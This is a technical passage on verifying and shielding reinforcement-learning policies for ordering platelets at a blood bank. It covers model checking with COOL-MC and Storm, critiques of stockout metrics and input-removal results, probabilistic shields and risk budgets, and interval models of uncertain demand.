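If a model is small enough for researchers to compute the best possible policy, they can also use *model checking* to compute how likely a trained policy is to run out of stock. Model checking computes this probability directly from a complete mathematical model, so it has no sampling error. The usual alternative is to simulate the policy many times and count the failures. A thousand simulated runs are enough to estimate a risk of 3% to within about one percentage point, but a million runs will probably miss a risk of one in a billion.

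The checks on DeepRM and Pensieve mostly concerned single decisions. Shortages develop over days of orders and demand, so their risk is a *closed-loop property*, which depends on the policy and the blood bank together. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a check at every step and still become unsafe as errors add up. They also warn that checks over many steps need much more computation.

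### How COOL-MC builds the chain

Gross and three colleagues introduced COOL-MC in 2022. It connects reinforcement learning software to Storm, a program that computes probabilities in models with random events. The user supplies an MDP, a trained policy and a question, such as how likely the shelf is to become empty. COOL-MC then works as follows:

1. Begin with the starting state.
2. Run the network on that state to get its order.
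3. Look up every state that could follow this order, and add these states and their probabilities to the chain.
4. Do the same for each new state until no new ones appear. States that already settle the question, such as an empty shelf, need no further steps.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm.

On the Monday from the earlier example, the bank has four units on their last day and six with three days left, and the policy orders eight. Demand can be anything from 0 to 20 units, but these 21 possibilities lead to only seven different stocks on Tuesday morning. Any demand up to four leaves 14 units, because any of the four oldest units left unused expire, and any demand of ten or more leaves only the eight fresh ones. COOL-MC needs to follow only these seven stocks. A search through the whole MDP would also have to follow the 20 other orders the bank could have placed, which makes 147 possible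 stocks by Tuesday.

The result is the *induced chain*, a Markov chain in which everything the policy does not decide is random. For the trained platelet policy, Gross reports a chain of 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, whereas the whole model has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions.

The saving is not always so large. In one of the 2022 tests, a policy that avoided moving obstacles on a grid reached 93% of the model's states, although its chain had only a quarter of the model's transitions. With fewer transitions, Storm could check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which was too little for the whole model. On a slightly larger grid, Storm could not check the chain either.

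### A chain with three states

Suppose that a shelf is stocked, low or empty each morning. The bank can place a small order or a large one, and the trained policy always places a small one. The chances for the next morning are then:

| This morning | Stocked tomorrow | Low tomorrow | Empty tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Low | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Let *p*ᴮ(stocked) be the chance that a stocked shelf becomes empty within *B* days, and *p*ᴮ(low) the same chance for a low shelf. Both are zero when *B* is zero. For longer periods, each follows from the chances for one day fewer:

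$$p_B(\text{stocked})=0.9\,p_{B-1}(\text{stocked})+0.1\,p_{B-1}(\text{low})$$

$$p_B(\text{low})=0.7\,p_{B-1}(\text{stocked})+0.2\,p_{B-1}(\text{low})+0.1$$

| Days allowed (*B*) | Starting from stocked | Starting from low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 13.1% |

The 2.1%, for example, is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12%. The risk from a stocked shelf is about 67% within 100 days and 100% with no time limit, because the shelf keeps returning to low and can run out on any low morning. A useful question about stockouts therefore needs a time limit.

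In the notation that Gross uses, the question for three days is

$$P_{=?}\left(\lozenge^{\le 3}\ \text{empty}\right)$$

The diamond means "eventually", ≤ 3 limits the number of steps, and *P* with "=?" is a query for the probability. Replacing "=?" with "≤ 0.05" changes the query to whether the risk is at most 5%.

Storm can also find the lowest risk any policy could achieve. This requires the whole MDP, because Storm has to compare the possible orders at every step. Suppose a large order on a morning when stock is low changes the chances in the second row to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The lowest-risk policy would place the large order on those mornings, and the three-day risk starting from a stocked shelf would fall from 2.1% to 0.4%.

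### The results for the platelet policy

Gross applied this method to the PPO policy described earlier. All the figures are calculated from the model and cover 200 steps, or 100 days.

| Event | Trained policy | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| The shelf becomes empty | 2.9% | About 3 in 10 billion |
| The shelf becomes full | 1.05% | 0 |
| The shelf becomes empty without first falling below five units | 1.5% | Not reported |

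Gross repeated the first two calculations for periods from 150 to 400 steps, and the chance of an empty shelf rose steadily. If the risk is about the same every week, a 2.9% risk over 100 days is about 0.2% per weekend, or 10% per year.

The third result is about warning. It uses the "until" operator, written *U*, which requires one condition to hold at every step until another becomes true:

$$P_{=?}\left(\text{stock}\ge 5\ \ U^{\le 200}\ \text{empty}\right)$$

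Gross concludes from the ratio of 1.5% to 2.9% that about half of all stockouts follow a gradual decline that would give staff time to intervene, while the rest come from a single surge in demand. The calculation doesn't quite support this, because more than half of stockouts may be sudden. If stock dips to four units in week 2, recovers, and then drops from eight to zero in week 10, the 1.5% doesn't include the stockout, even though the dip in week 2 gave no useful warning of it. Measuring the share properly would require the model to record the previous morning's stock.

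A sudden stockout can happen without an unusual surge in demand. Sunday demand averages 3.25 units but reaches five or more on 23% of Sundays, and no delivery comes on Monday morning. A bank with five units on Sunday morning therefore has a nearly one in four chance of having none left the next day.

### Patients can go without while the shelf is never empty

Because Gross counts stock after the morning delivery, the shelf can be empty only on a morning when nothing arrives. If the bank orders something every weekday, this can happen only on Sunday and Monday mornings.

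Unmet demand is much more common than an empty shelf. By the earlier weekend calculation, the bank's 30-unit limit alone gives every policy at least a 4.6% chance of a shortage over 100 days. The trained policy's chance of a shortage must therefore be higher than its 2.9% chance of an empty shelf.

The trained policy's shortage risk could be far higher than its chance of an empty shelf. A bank with exactly 13 fresh units every Saturday morning would have a 0.2% chance of an empty shelf by Monday, or 2.8% over 14 weekends, almost the same as the trained policy's. But it would run short before Tuesday's delivery on 27% of weekends, and its chance of at least one shortage in the 14 weeks would be nearly 99%. The trained policy's weekend stock varies, so its own shortage risk could be much lower than this, and the published probabilities are not enough to determine it.

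The best average penalty during training was 47.13 points per run. Each missing unit adds five points, so the policy was at most 9.4 units short per run on average at that point. That is up to 38 transfusions out of about 2,000, or 1.8% of demand. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the penalty must have come from waste.

The lowest possible risk, reported as 3 in 10 billion, is an even worse measure of patient safety. On Friday morning, the stock and the new order together cannot exceed 30 units. If the bank meets every request on Friday, the shelf will be empty by Monday whenever total demand from Friday to Sunday reaches 30 units. The chance of this is about 4 in a million per weekend, or roughly 1 in 20,000 over 100 days. No policy that always meets Friday's demand can have a lower risk than this, yet the reported minimum is more than 100,000 times lower.

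A policy can get that low only by turning patients away. The bank can let its stock run down to one unit by Friday morning, turn away nearly every patient that day, and start the weekend with the 29 units it ordered for Saturday.

A deliberately bad policy that orders one unit a day from Monday to Thursday and fills the store on Friday would fail to meet about a fifth of all requests, or roughly 30 transfusions a week. Yet by the published rules, its chance of an empty shelf over 100 days would be only around 1 in 100 billion once the weekly pattern has settled. This is lower than Gross's minimum, perhaps because the minimum includes some extra risk from the starting stock.

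### How much of the gap is poor learning?

Gross compares the policy's 2.9% stockout risk with the minimum possible, 3 in 10 billion. But the policy learned to minimise the combined cost of shortages and waste, the two things Haijema and colleagues set out to reduce in the original model. Even perfect learning would not have produced the policy with the lowest stockout risk. A better comparison would be the stockout risk of the lowest-cost policy. The model is small enough for Storm to compute this, but Gross does not report it.

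The earlier arithmetic suggested that the cheapest policy would bring stock plus order to about 26 units on Fridays. As a rough estimate, the shelf would then be empty by Monday on about 1 weekend in 6,000, which gives a 0.2% chance over 100 days. If that is right, imperfect learning explains most of the trained policy's 2.9% risk, and the difference in goals explains the much larger ratio between 0.2% and 3 in 10 billion. But the estimate is sensitive to the Friday total, and with 24 units instead of 26, the risk would be about 1.2%.

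COOL-MC was also used for a fairer comparison of this kind. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) trained a policy on a simplified model of sepsis and rewarded it only for survival, the outcome that Storm then checked. The trained policy's survival probability was 87.51%, equal to the best possible. A close match was likely, because the network began by imitating the best policy and a safety mechanism replaced any worse action during training.

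### The property that a blood bank should check

To measure shortages, the model has to record whether demand exceeded stock. Stock alone cannot reveal this afterwards, because a bank with seven units is left with none whether patients requested seven or twelve. One additional yes-or-no variable, set each time the model draws a day's demand, is enough:

$$\text{short}=\begin{cases}\text{yes}&\text{if demand}>\text{stock}\\ \text{no}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

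The question for Storm is then

$$P_{=?}\left(\lozenge^{\le 200}\ \text{short}\right)$$

This still treats a day that is one unit short like a day that is ten units short. A bank should therefore also compute the expected number of missing units over the 100 days:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100}\ \sum_{k=0}^{20}p_{t,k}\,\max(0,\,k-\text{stock}_t)\right]$$

where *p*ₜ,ₖ is the probability that demand on day *t* is *k* units. Gross's model already contains the inner sum, as part of the penalty for each day, so this calculation needs no new variable. The trained policy and the deliberately bad one would look completely different on both measures.

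Gross's check for waste has a similar problem. A full shelf means 30 units after the morning delivery. Stock plus order cannot exceed 30, so the shelf can be full only if the policy ordered up to the limit and then nobody requested any platelets and none expired, or if the shelf was empty and the policy ordered 30. The 1.05% therefore mostly reflects days with no demand. In the model, about one Tuesday in 150 has no demand, because requests come in blocks of four pools. If hospitals requested pools one at a time, with the same average of 20, such a Tuesday would occur about twice in a billion weeks.

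A bank can discard platelets every week without ever being full. The deliberately bad policy would usually discard several units on Wednesday nights. The model should instead record whether the number of units on their last day exceeds demand, and add up how many expire.

All this follows from the rules in the paper, and the code could differ in ways that matter. For instance, the paper states in one place that every action is always available and in another that the bank cannot order more than it has room for. *MC PIA*, a guide to an older version of COOL-MC, warns that a policy may choose an unavailable action in training and receive a penalty. The platelet paper does not explain what happens if the trained network chooses such an action during the check. If the software replaced an oversized order with zero, nothing would arrive the next morning, and the shelf could empty on a weekday.

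### Removing inputs from the network

Gross also tried to find out what the trained policy relies on to avoid stockouts. One method, from Gross and Spieker's *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), is to cut all the connections from one of the network's inputs, rebuild the chain and compute the risk again. If the risk does not change, they conclude that the input does not affect this aspect of safety. In one of their tests, removing an input from an obstacle-avoidance policy reduced its chance of avoiding a collision from 68% to 25%.

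For the platelet policy, the results were:

| Input removed | Change in the chance of an empty shelf | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Units with five days left | Up 1,048% | About 33% |
| Units with four days left | Up 883% | About 29% |
| Units with one or two days left, or the weekday | Down by up to 30% | At least 2.0% |
| Pending order | None | 2.9% |

Gross concludes that the policy depends heavily on information about fresh stock. But cutting an input's connections has the same effect as setting the input to zero, and zero is an ordinary value for fresh stock. A sensible policy that received this value every day would, if anything, order more and have fewer stockouts.

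Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a value inside a network. *Deletion* removes information that the network was using, and *spoofing* inserts false information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that did the least harm. In tests on GPT-2, an early language model, replacing values with this constant typically caused 11% as much damage as replacing them with zero. Most of the apparent importance of those parts of the network under zero replacement therefore came from spoofing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which zeros create inputs unlike any in the training data and so distort measures of importance.

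Both problems probably affect the platelet result, because the age of the stock also reveals the day of the week. Units with five days left arrived this morning, and those with four days left arrived yesterday. If the bank orders every weekday, the usual pattern is:

| Day | Five days left | Four days left |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | None |
| Tuesday | Some | None |
| Wednesday to Saturday | Some | Some |
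| Sunday | None | Some |

Setting the freshest stock to zero makes the network's input on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday resemble its Sunday input. The bank cannot order on Sundays, so training gave the network no reason to learn a sensible order for that pattern. If the network's orders for it are too small, the altered policy would enter the weekend with too little stock. This would explain the jump to 33% even if the policy does not normally need to know the exact amount of fresh stock. This is only a hypothesis, but Gross could test it by examining the altered policy's Friday orders, or by using a typical stock level instead of zero.

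Orders arrive the next morning, before the policy places another, so nothing is pending when it decides and the pending order gives it no information. This explains the zero effect of the pending order more simply than the paper's explanation that the policy learned to work without this information.

### Does the policy order too little on certain days?

The weekday result is the most relevant to the warning in Gross's introduction. If the policy used the weekday to build up stock before weekends, removing that input should have caused more stockouts. The risk instead fell slightly, so in this model the weekday input does not seem to help the policy avoid stockouts.

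But the altered policy can still infer the day from the age of its stock. Monday is also day zero in the model, so cutting this input makes every day look like Monday. The result does not show whether the original policy orders too little on Fridays.

A second method suggests that the weekday does affect orders. Gross shuffled the values of one input at a time and labelled each state with the input whose shuffling most often changed the order. From the initial state, the policy takes an average of three steps to reach a state labelled with the weekday. An input can change many orders yet have little effect on a particular risk. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) similarly notes that another method measures how inputs contribute to a policy's decisions but not to its performance.

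It would be easier to look for low orders directly. COOL-MC can label every state in the chain with the day and the order, and Gross gives the chance of ordering nothing on a Monday as an example query, but the paper reports no result for it. For a blood bank, it would be most useful to compute the chance that stock plus order on a Friday falls below the amount needed to last until Tuesday, and how many of the later shortages follow such a Friday. These two figures could show whether the systematic under-ordering Gross warns about occurs, at least for this policy and model.

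### Replacing large orders with small ones

In another experiment, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The chance of an empty shelf fell only slightly, from 2.9% to 2.87%, and the chance of a full one fell from 1.05% to 1.03%. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the chain's states, and Gross infers that it does so when stock is already plentiful.

This may be true, but the definition of "empty" could produce the same result. Orders of 6 and 14 both prevent an empty shelf the next morning, because either delivery puts something on the shelf. From Monday to Thursday, the smaller order could leave up to eight more units of demand (32 transfusions) unmet the next day without adding to the count of empty mornings. It could even reduce the risk at the weekend, since lower stock on Friday morning leaves room for a larger order. The smaller order directly makes an empty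 shelf more likely only on Fridays.

The 11.8% is also a share of states, not of days. The chain includes states that the policy hardly ever reaches, and each counts as much as a state it visits every week. For example, the policy takes an average of about 400 million steps, or more than 500,000 years, to place its first order of 19 units. The 14-unit orders could therefore make up half of all orders or almost none.

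Each experiment shows exactly how a particular change to the policy would alter the risk in the model. The new risk includes the effect of the policy's response to the change, such as larger orders on the following days. The experiments do not show why training produced a policy with a 2.9% risk. To find that out, as with Pensieve's stall penalty, we would have to change the suspected cause and retrain.

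### Other starting points, policies and conditions

The figure of 2.9% applies to one trained network and is not a general estimate for PPO. It also depends entirely on the assumed demand, delivery times and rules. In a similar study of bridge maintenance, Gross found a 3.5% chance of a safety violation over 20 years, when the lowest possible was 0%. That study used invented deterioration probabilities, and Gross advises caution about the absolute figures. The platelet demand comes from a real blood bank, but only one.

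The calculation also starts from a single stock level. The starting point may matter little over 100 days, but a manager with only four units left may want to know the risk for the next week. The sepsis study adds an artificial starting state that leads to each of 716 patient conditions with a probability equal to the share of patients in the data who arrived in that condition. A blood bank could do the same with its past opening stocks, or run a separate calculation from the worst of them.

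An unusual event, such as a failed delivery or a refrigerator breakdown, can also leave the bank with a stock that is in none of the chain's 5,209 states. The published result then does not cover what the policy does next. To learn the risk, somebody would have to rebuild the chain from the new stock and, if the delivery could fail again, add that possibility to the model.

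## Blocking unsafe orders while the policy runs

A *shield* is a separate piece of software that blocks or replaces any order that would make a shortage too likely. Checking a policy before use shows how risky it is but does not change its orders. Because the guarantee comes from the shield, the neural network does not need to be easier to interpret.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the idea from earlier work on other kinds of software and adapted it to reinforcement learning. Its shields enforce rules such as "the level of a water tank should never fall below 1 liter", and otherwise interfere with the policy as little as possible.

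### How a shield works

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to build one:

1. Model everything that affects safety. For a blood bank, this means stock by age, the weekday, demand and deliveries. The model can leave out anything that affects only cost.
2. For each state and action, compute the lowest risk that is still achievable afterwards.
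3. Allow the action only if this risk is below a chosen threshold.

Let *β*ₕ(*s*) be the lowest achievable chance of a shortage within *h* steps of state *s*. It is 1 if the shortage has already happened, and 0 if no steps remain and none has happened. Otherwise

$$\beta_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\beta_{h-1}(s')$$

where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The shield allows an action if its own sum is at most the threshold. Storm did the same kind of calculation to find the lowest possible risk of an empty shelf in Gross's model, but a shield needs the answer for every state it might meet.

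A shield can act before the danger is visible because its calculation covers several future steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Similarly, a blood bank that can't order on Saturday has to prepare for the weekend by Friday.

A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose freely, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. Some versions of PPO accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that supplies the list automatically. A post-shield works with any policy, but during training the reward should be assigned to the action the shield carried out. Otherwise, the policy will associate that reward with the unsafe action it proposed.

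A policy trained with a shield may also depend on it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies that received no feedback about unsafe actions failed to learn the safety rules. A blood bank that trains a policy this way should not remove the shield later.

Some shields give an absolute guarantee by assuming the worst case for everything the policy doesn't control. This cannot work for platelets, because demand in Gross's model can reach 20 units on any day, so Saturday to Monday could require 60 units, twice what the bank can store. A *probabilistic* shield instead allows actions whose risk is low enough.

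### A 1% limit for each weekend

Suppose the managers accept at most a 1% chance of running short between Saturday morning and Tuesday's delivery. According to the earlier weekend figures, the risk is 1.4% with 19 units on Saturday morning and 0.75% with 20, so the bank needs at least 20.

The policy orders on Friday morning, before anyone knows Friday's demand. If that demand could use up everything on the shelf, only the new order is certain to be there on Saturday. A shield that must meet the limit whatever happens on Friday therefore has to require an order of at least 20 units. A pre-shield would let the policy choose only from orders of at least 20, while a post-shield would raise a smaller order, such as 12, to 20.

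A less cautious shield could average over Friday's possible demand. Suppose the bank has ten units on Friday morning, all fresh enough to last until Monday night. An order of 17 then gives a weekend risk of 1.2%, and an order of 18 gives 0.6%, so the shield would require only 18. The average for 18 comes from these possibilities:

| Friday's demand | Chance | Stock on Saturday morning | Weekend risk |
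|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 67% | 21 to 28 | 0.15% on average |
| 8 | 12% | 20 | 0.75% |
| 9 | 9% | 19 | 1.4% |
| 10 or more | 12% | 18 | 2.6% |

The two designs differ more when the bank has 14 units on Friday morning. Its storage limit then allows an order of at most 16. No order passes the cautious shield, because a very busy Friday could leave only those 16 units for the weekend. The averaging shield allows orders of 14, 15 or 16 units.

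The cautious shield could avoid this problem by never letting Friday's opening stock exceed ten units. But the bank would then run short on at least one Friday in 15, and the weekend rule does not count those shortages. Gross's check for an empty shelf has the same flaw, so the shield's rule needs to cover every day of the week.

### Small risks add up

A bank that starts every Saturday with 20 units meets the 1% limit each time. But if weekends are independent, its chance of at least one shortage in 52 weekends is

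$$1-(1-0.0075)^{52}\approx 32\%$$

If the risk were the full 1% every weekend, the risk over a year would be 41%. A manager told that the shield "keeps the risk below 1%" could easily mistake this for the yearly risk.

The ACM overview acknowledges the same weakness in the probabilistic shields it recommends. These shields allow any action after which the policy could still meet the limit by acting safely from then on, but they do not count the risks it has already taken. A policy can therefore take a small risk at every step and exceed the limit in total.

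In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested shields on several tasks, including one simulated task in which a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. A policy trained without regard to safety had a 47.9% chance of failure. With the limit on that chance set at 1%, a shield that judged each action separately allowed all the policy's actions, so the chance stayed at 47.9%. A new shield that took the policy's earlier choices into account reduced it to 1.0%.

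Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a total limit and avoid interfering with every policy that meets it. In their example, chance leads to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and one that always fails. With a limit of 50%, a policy may take the failing action in one state but not in both. The shield has information only about the state that came up, not about what the policy would have done in the other. Allowing the failing action in both states lets some policies fail every time, while blocking it in either state interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

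### A risk budget for the whole year

One solution is to make the remaining risk part of the state, as Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose. The policy then sees both the stock and an allowance *q*, the largest chance of failure it may still run. With each action, it also chooses a new allowance *q′* for every state that could follow. The shield enforces two conditions:

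$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')$$

The average of the new allowances cannot exceed the old allowance, and no state's allowance can be below the lowest risk achievable from that state.

Suppose a bank can set Saturday's stock directly and wants at most a 5% chance of a shortage in a year. Stocking 20 units on the first weekend uses 0.75 percentage points, leaving an allowance of about 4.3% if no shortage happens. After six weekends like this, only 0.6% remains, so the shield blocks a seventh. The bank would then need 26 units every Saturday for the rest of the year. It would do better to stock 23 every week, which gives a total risk of 4.3%. Training can find a sensible way to spread the risk because the policy controls the allowances as well as the orders.

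The Friday example shows why the allowances need to differ between outcomes. A busy Friday can leave 18 units and a 2.6% risk, which exceeds a 1% limit if the shield applies that limit again on Saturday. With a budget, this outcome can have an allowance of 2.6% as long as quieter Fridays have smaller ones.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the limit during and after training. If the lowest risks are exact, the best shielded policy is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. They tested the method with PPO on six simulated tasks with up to about 100,000 states and limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded policies met every limit. Two constraint-based methods also seemed to learn to meet the limits, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The shield's main drawback was slower learning, especially where the quickest route to the goal was unsafe.

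In one task, which resembles ordering stock, the policy fills a buffer of streamed data at a fast or slow rate while the viewer uses the data up. The shield limits how often the policy can choose the fast rate. It does not prevent an empty buffer, which only lowers the reward. A similar shield at a blood bank would limit the number of rush orders, while shortages would only lower the reward.

A risk budget needs a time limit, just as a model-checking question does. It also covers only the first shortage. After that, the allowance is 100% and the shield no longer restricts orders, so the bank would have to start a new budget immediately.

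A simpler method is to fix a limit for each decision so that the limits add up to the total. This works because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. For a 1% limit over a year, each of the 52 weekends could have a limit of 0.019%, which requires 25 units every Saturday instead of 20. If all 25 are fresh on Saturday and the bank always uses them first, an average of about 2.2 units would expire by Wednesday night, compared with 0.4 for a stock of 20. *RECREG* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for rules about sequences of events, which could include "never run short two days in a row".

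### If the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee applies directly only to its model of the blood bank. If one Tuesday delivery in ten is a day late, the risk with 20 units is about 2.3%, but a shield that assumes deliveries are on time will still calculate 0.75% and allow the order.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from mining, in which a pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The shield is designed for a mine where high water and methane never occur together, so its behaviour is undefined if they do.

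The usual reply is to make the model pessimistic. Alshiekh and colleagues do not require a complete description of the environment, but their simplified model must allow for everything the real environment might do. If the model included the correct one-in-ten chance of a late delivery, the shield would require 22 units. This approach covers only problems that somebody has thought of, and allowing for each one increases the stock required.

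A shield can also learn its model as it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a statistical method that predicts what will happen next and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Before each action, the shield checks whether a simple backup policy could still return the system to a region known to be safe. If the risk that it couldn't is too high, the backup policy takes over. The risk limits for the separate steps add up to the total limit, as in the weekend example.

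The shield was tested on ten simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and steering around obstacles. By the end of training, it kept the system safe in every test run, although the proof guaranteed only 90–99%, depending on the task. Some violations occurred early in training, while the learned model was still inaccurate. A blood bank could reduce these early violations by first fitting the model to past records, but those records may not show unmet demand.

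The method also needs a backup policy and a safe region from the start. In the hardest task, controlling a hopping robot, the robot stayed safe, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it.

*ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Its theoretical results are for deterministic environments, so they do not cover random demand for platelets.

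### How much freedom a shield takes away

Some shields rarely intervene, which matters because a shield that intervenes constantly makes the learned policy pointless. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for a simple navigation task and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet formal verification found unsafe inputs for all of them. In a further test without a shield, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%. A shield reduced these rates to zero and changed 5% to 11% of the actions.

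The shield still had to check every action, which made the system 31 to 40 times slower. Corsi and colleagues therefore verified in advance where each policy was safe, and used the shield only in the remaining situations. This took about two hours of preparation per policy and cut the slowdown to a factor of 13 to 22. The extra speed matters for a robot that makes many decisions a second, but hardly for a blood bank that orders once a day. The bank could more usefully record how often the shield changes an order, since a sudden rise would suggest that the policy or the demand had changed.

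Allowing a little risk can give the policy much more freedom. In Heck and colleagues' drone-delivery task, a shield that allowed only the safest actions accepted 55% of a cautious policy's choices. Their new shield accepted 81% while keeping the total risk below 1%. The ACM overview reports that, for a drone flying in wind, policies behind shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than policies with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk.

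The backup may sometimes perform better than the learned policy, in which case a shield that replaced every order would be an improvement. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) includes a simulated inventory task in which the best possible reward is 11,266. A simple rule that ordered a fixed quantity whenever stock fell to a set level earned 10,949, while the best learned policy, trained with constraints but no shield, earned about 7,600.

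### What has been tried on stock and supplies

We found no test of a shield that limits the probability of a shortage, of platelets or anything else. Gross cites several papers on shielding, but the platelet study does not use a shield.

The closest work on inventory is *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs* (Lim and Bloem, 2026), which simulates weekly orders for 50 products. Before each order, its software sets a minimum quantity for each product to keep that product's stock above zero. It also limits total stock, on the shelf and in transit, and the associated carbon emissions.

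The minimum orders kept stock higher. In a version without the limits on totals, the lowest average stock of any product in any week was 0.16 units. Removing the minimum orders lowered it to −5.3, which is possible because the model's random noise can push stock below zero. But with all the limits in force, the system served only 56% of demand. The tight limit on shelf space left little room for reserve stock.

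Even so, stock exceeded the shelf limit in 81.5% of the simulated weeks, by an average of 5% over all weeks. Lim and Bloem prove that their limits always hold if orders continuously satisfy certain conditions. In the simulation, however, the software adjusted orders only once a week and could relax the shelf limit when it conflicted with the minimum orders. These differences probably explain most of the violations. A bank that bought such a system relying on the proof could therefore exceed its shelf limit far more often than it expected.

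*Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) adjusts orders to respect shared resource limits, which prevents impossible orders but not shortages. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) studies a problem closer to shortages, a simulated chemical plant whose last storage units must not run empty. A shield for one of these units cannot guarantee this by itself, because the units that supply it might run out. Its guarantee holds only if their shields keep them from running out. These guarantees have to be established in order, because they can fail if they depend on each other. For example, if two hospitals each rely on the other for emergency platelets, both shields may calculate a low risk, but a surge in demand at both would leave neither with any to send.

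### When no order is safe enough

A shield can choose only among orders that the bank could place anyway. In Gross's model, the storage limit alone gives every policy at least a 16% chance of a shortage in a year. If the managers asked for a risk of at most 5%, the calculation would show that this was impossible, before the shield went into use. They would have to accept a higher risk or change something besides the orders.

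A shield can also run out of safe choices during use, even when its model is correct. In the Friday example with an order of 18, about one Saturday in five begins with fewer than 20 units and a risk above 1%. No new orders can be placed that day, so the shield has nothing to allow or block. The ACM overview recommends defining a *fallback* for such states, either the safest action available or a fixed one, such as landing a drone. Ordering has no equivalent of landing, because ordering nothing can be the most dangerous choice.

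On a weekday, the fallback could be the order with the lowest risk, with a warning to staff. At the weekend, it has to be something outside the policy's normal choices, such as placing an emergency order, borrowing from another hospital or postponing planned operations. Suppose the bank starts Saturday with 12 units, which gives a 37% chance of running short before Tuesday. Eight more units by Monday morning would reduce this to about 0.9%. The shield should therefore alert someone on Friday night, as soon as the weekend's stock is known, and that person needs the authority to order and a supplier who delivers at weekends.

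The model must also include the chance that the emergency order fails. If one in ten such orders never arrives, the risk for this weekend is about 4.5%.

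## Guarantees without a complete model of the environment

Exact model checking and most shields rely on the model's demand figures, and a modest error in these can change the risk a lot. If a bank has 20 units on Saturday morning and modelled demand averages 11.5 units before Tuesday's delivery, its calculated chance of running short is 0.75%. The chance rises to 1.9% if true average demand is 10% higher than modelled, and to 4.2% if it is 20% higher.

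The bank would need about nine weekends to clearly detect a 20% rise in weekend demand, because that demand varies so much by chance. Over those nine weekends, the chance of at least one shortage would be 32%, compared with 7% under the model.

Gross suggests repeating the model check with other demand levels, such as those expected in a pandemic. This covers only the levels someone thinks to check. Several other methods require less knowledge of the environment, but they usually provide weaker guarantees.

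### Interval models

An *interval MDP* gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such models as a game against an opponent called nature. The policy chooses an order, and nature then chooses the most harmful probabilities the ranges allow. If the risk is acceptable even then, it is acceptable for every set of probabilities within the ranges.

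For a fixed policy, let *r*ₕ(*s*) be the worst-case chance that the shelf becomes empty within *h* days of state *s*. Then

$$r_h(s)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,r_{h-1}(s')$$

where 𝒫(*s*) is the set of probability distributions that the ranges allow in state *s*. This is the ordinary model-checking calculation with a maximum added.

In the earlier example with three states, a low shelf had a 70% chance of being stocked the next morning, a 20% chance of staying low and a 10% chance of being empty. Suppose each figure could be wrong by five percentage points either way. Nature's worst choice then takes three steps to find:

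1. Give each outcome its lowest allowed probability, which is 65% for stocked, 15% for low and 5% for empty. That leaves 15% to hand out.
2. Give as much as possible to the most dangerous outcome. "Empty" can take ten points, which brings it to its limit of 15%.
3. Give the rest to the next most dangerous outcome. "Low" takes the last five points and ends at 20%.

The chance that a stocked shelf becomes low likewise rises from 10% to 15%. The risk that a stocked shelf is empty within three days rises from 2.1% to 4.6%. With the most favourable probabilities, it would be 0.5%. Errors of five percentage points in the daily probabilities therefore leave the three-day risk uncertain by a factor of nearly nine.

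Nature can choose again every day, so the 4.6% also covers conditions that change over time, as long as they stay within the ranges.

The ranges are usually estimated from counts. If a low shelf was empty the next morning on 10 of 100 occasions, the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability that a low shelf will be empty the next morning is about 5% to 18%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many observations.

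*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the interval method to a broad class of rules about long sequences of events, and finds that these rules are harder to check when a probability range includes zero. Over unlimited time, an event with a tiny fixed chance each day will eventually happen, but an event with no chance never will, so a range of 0% to 1% leaves both outcomes possible.

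### The cost of caution

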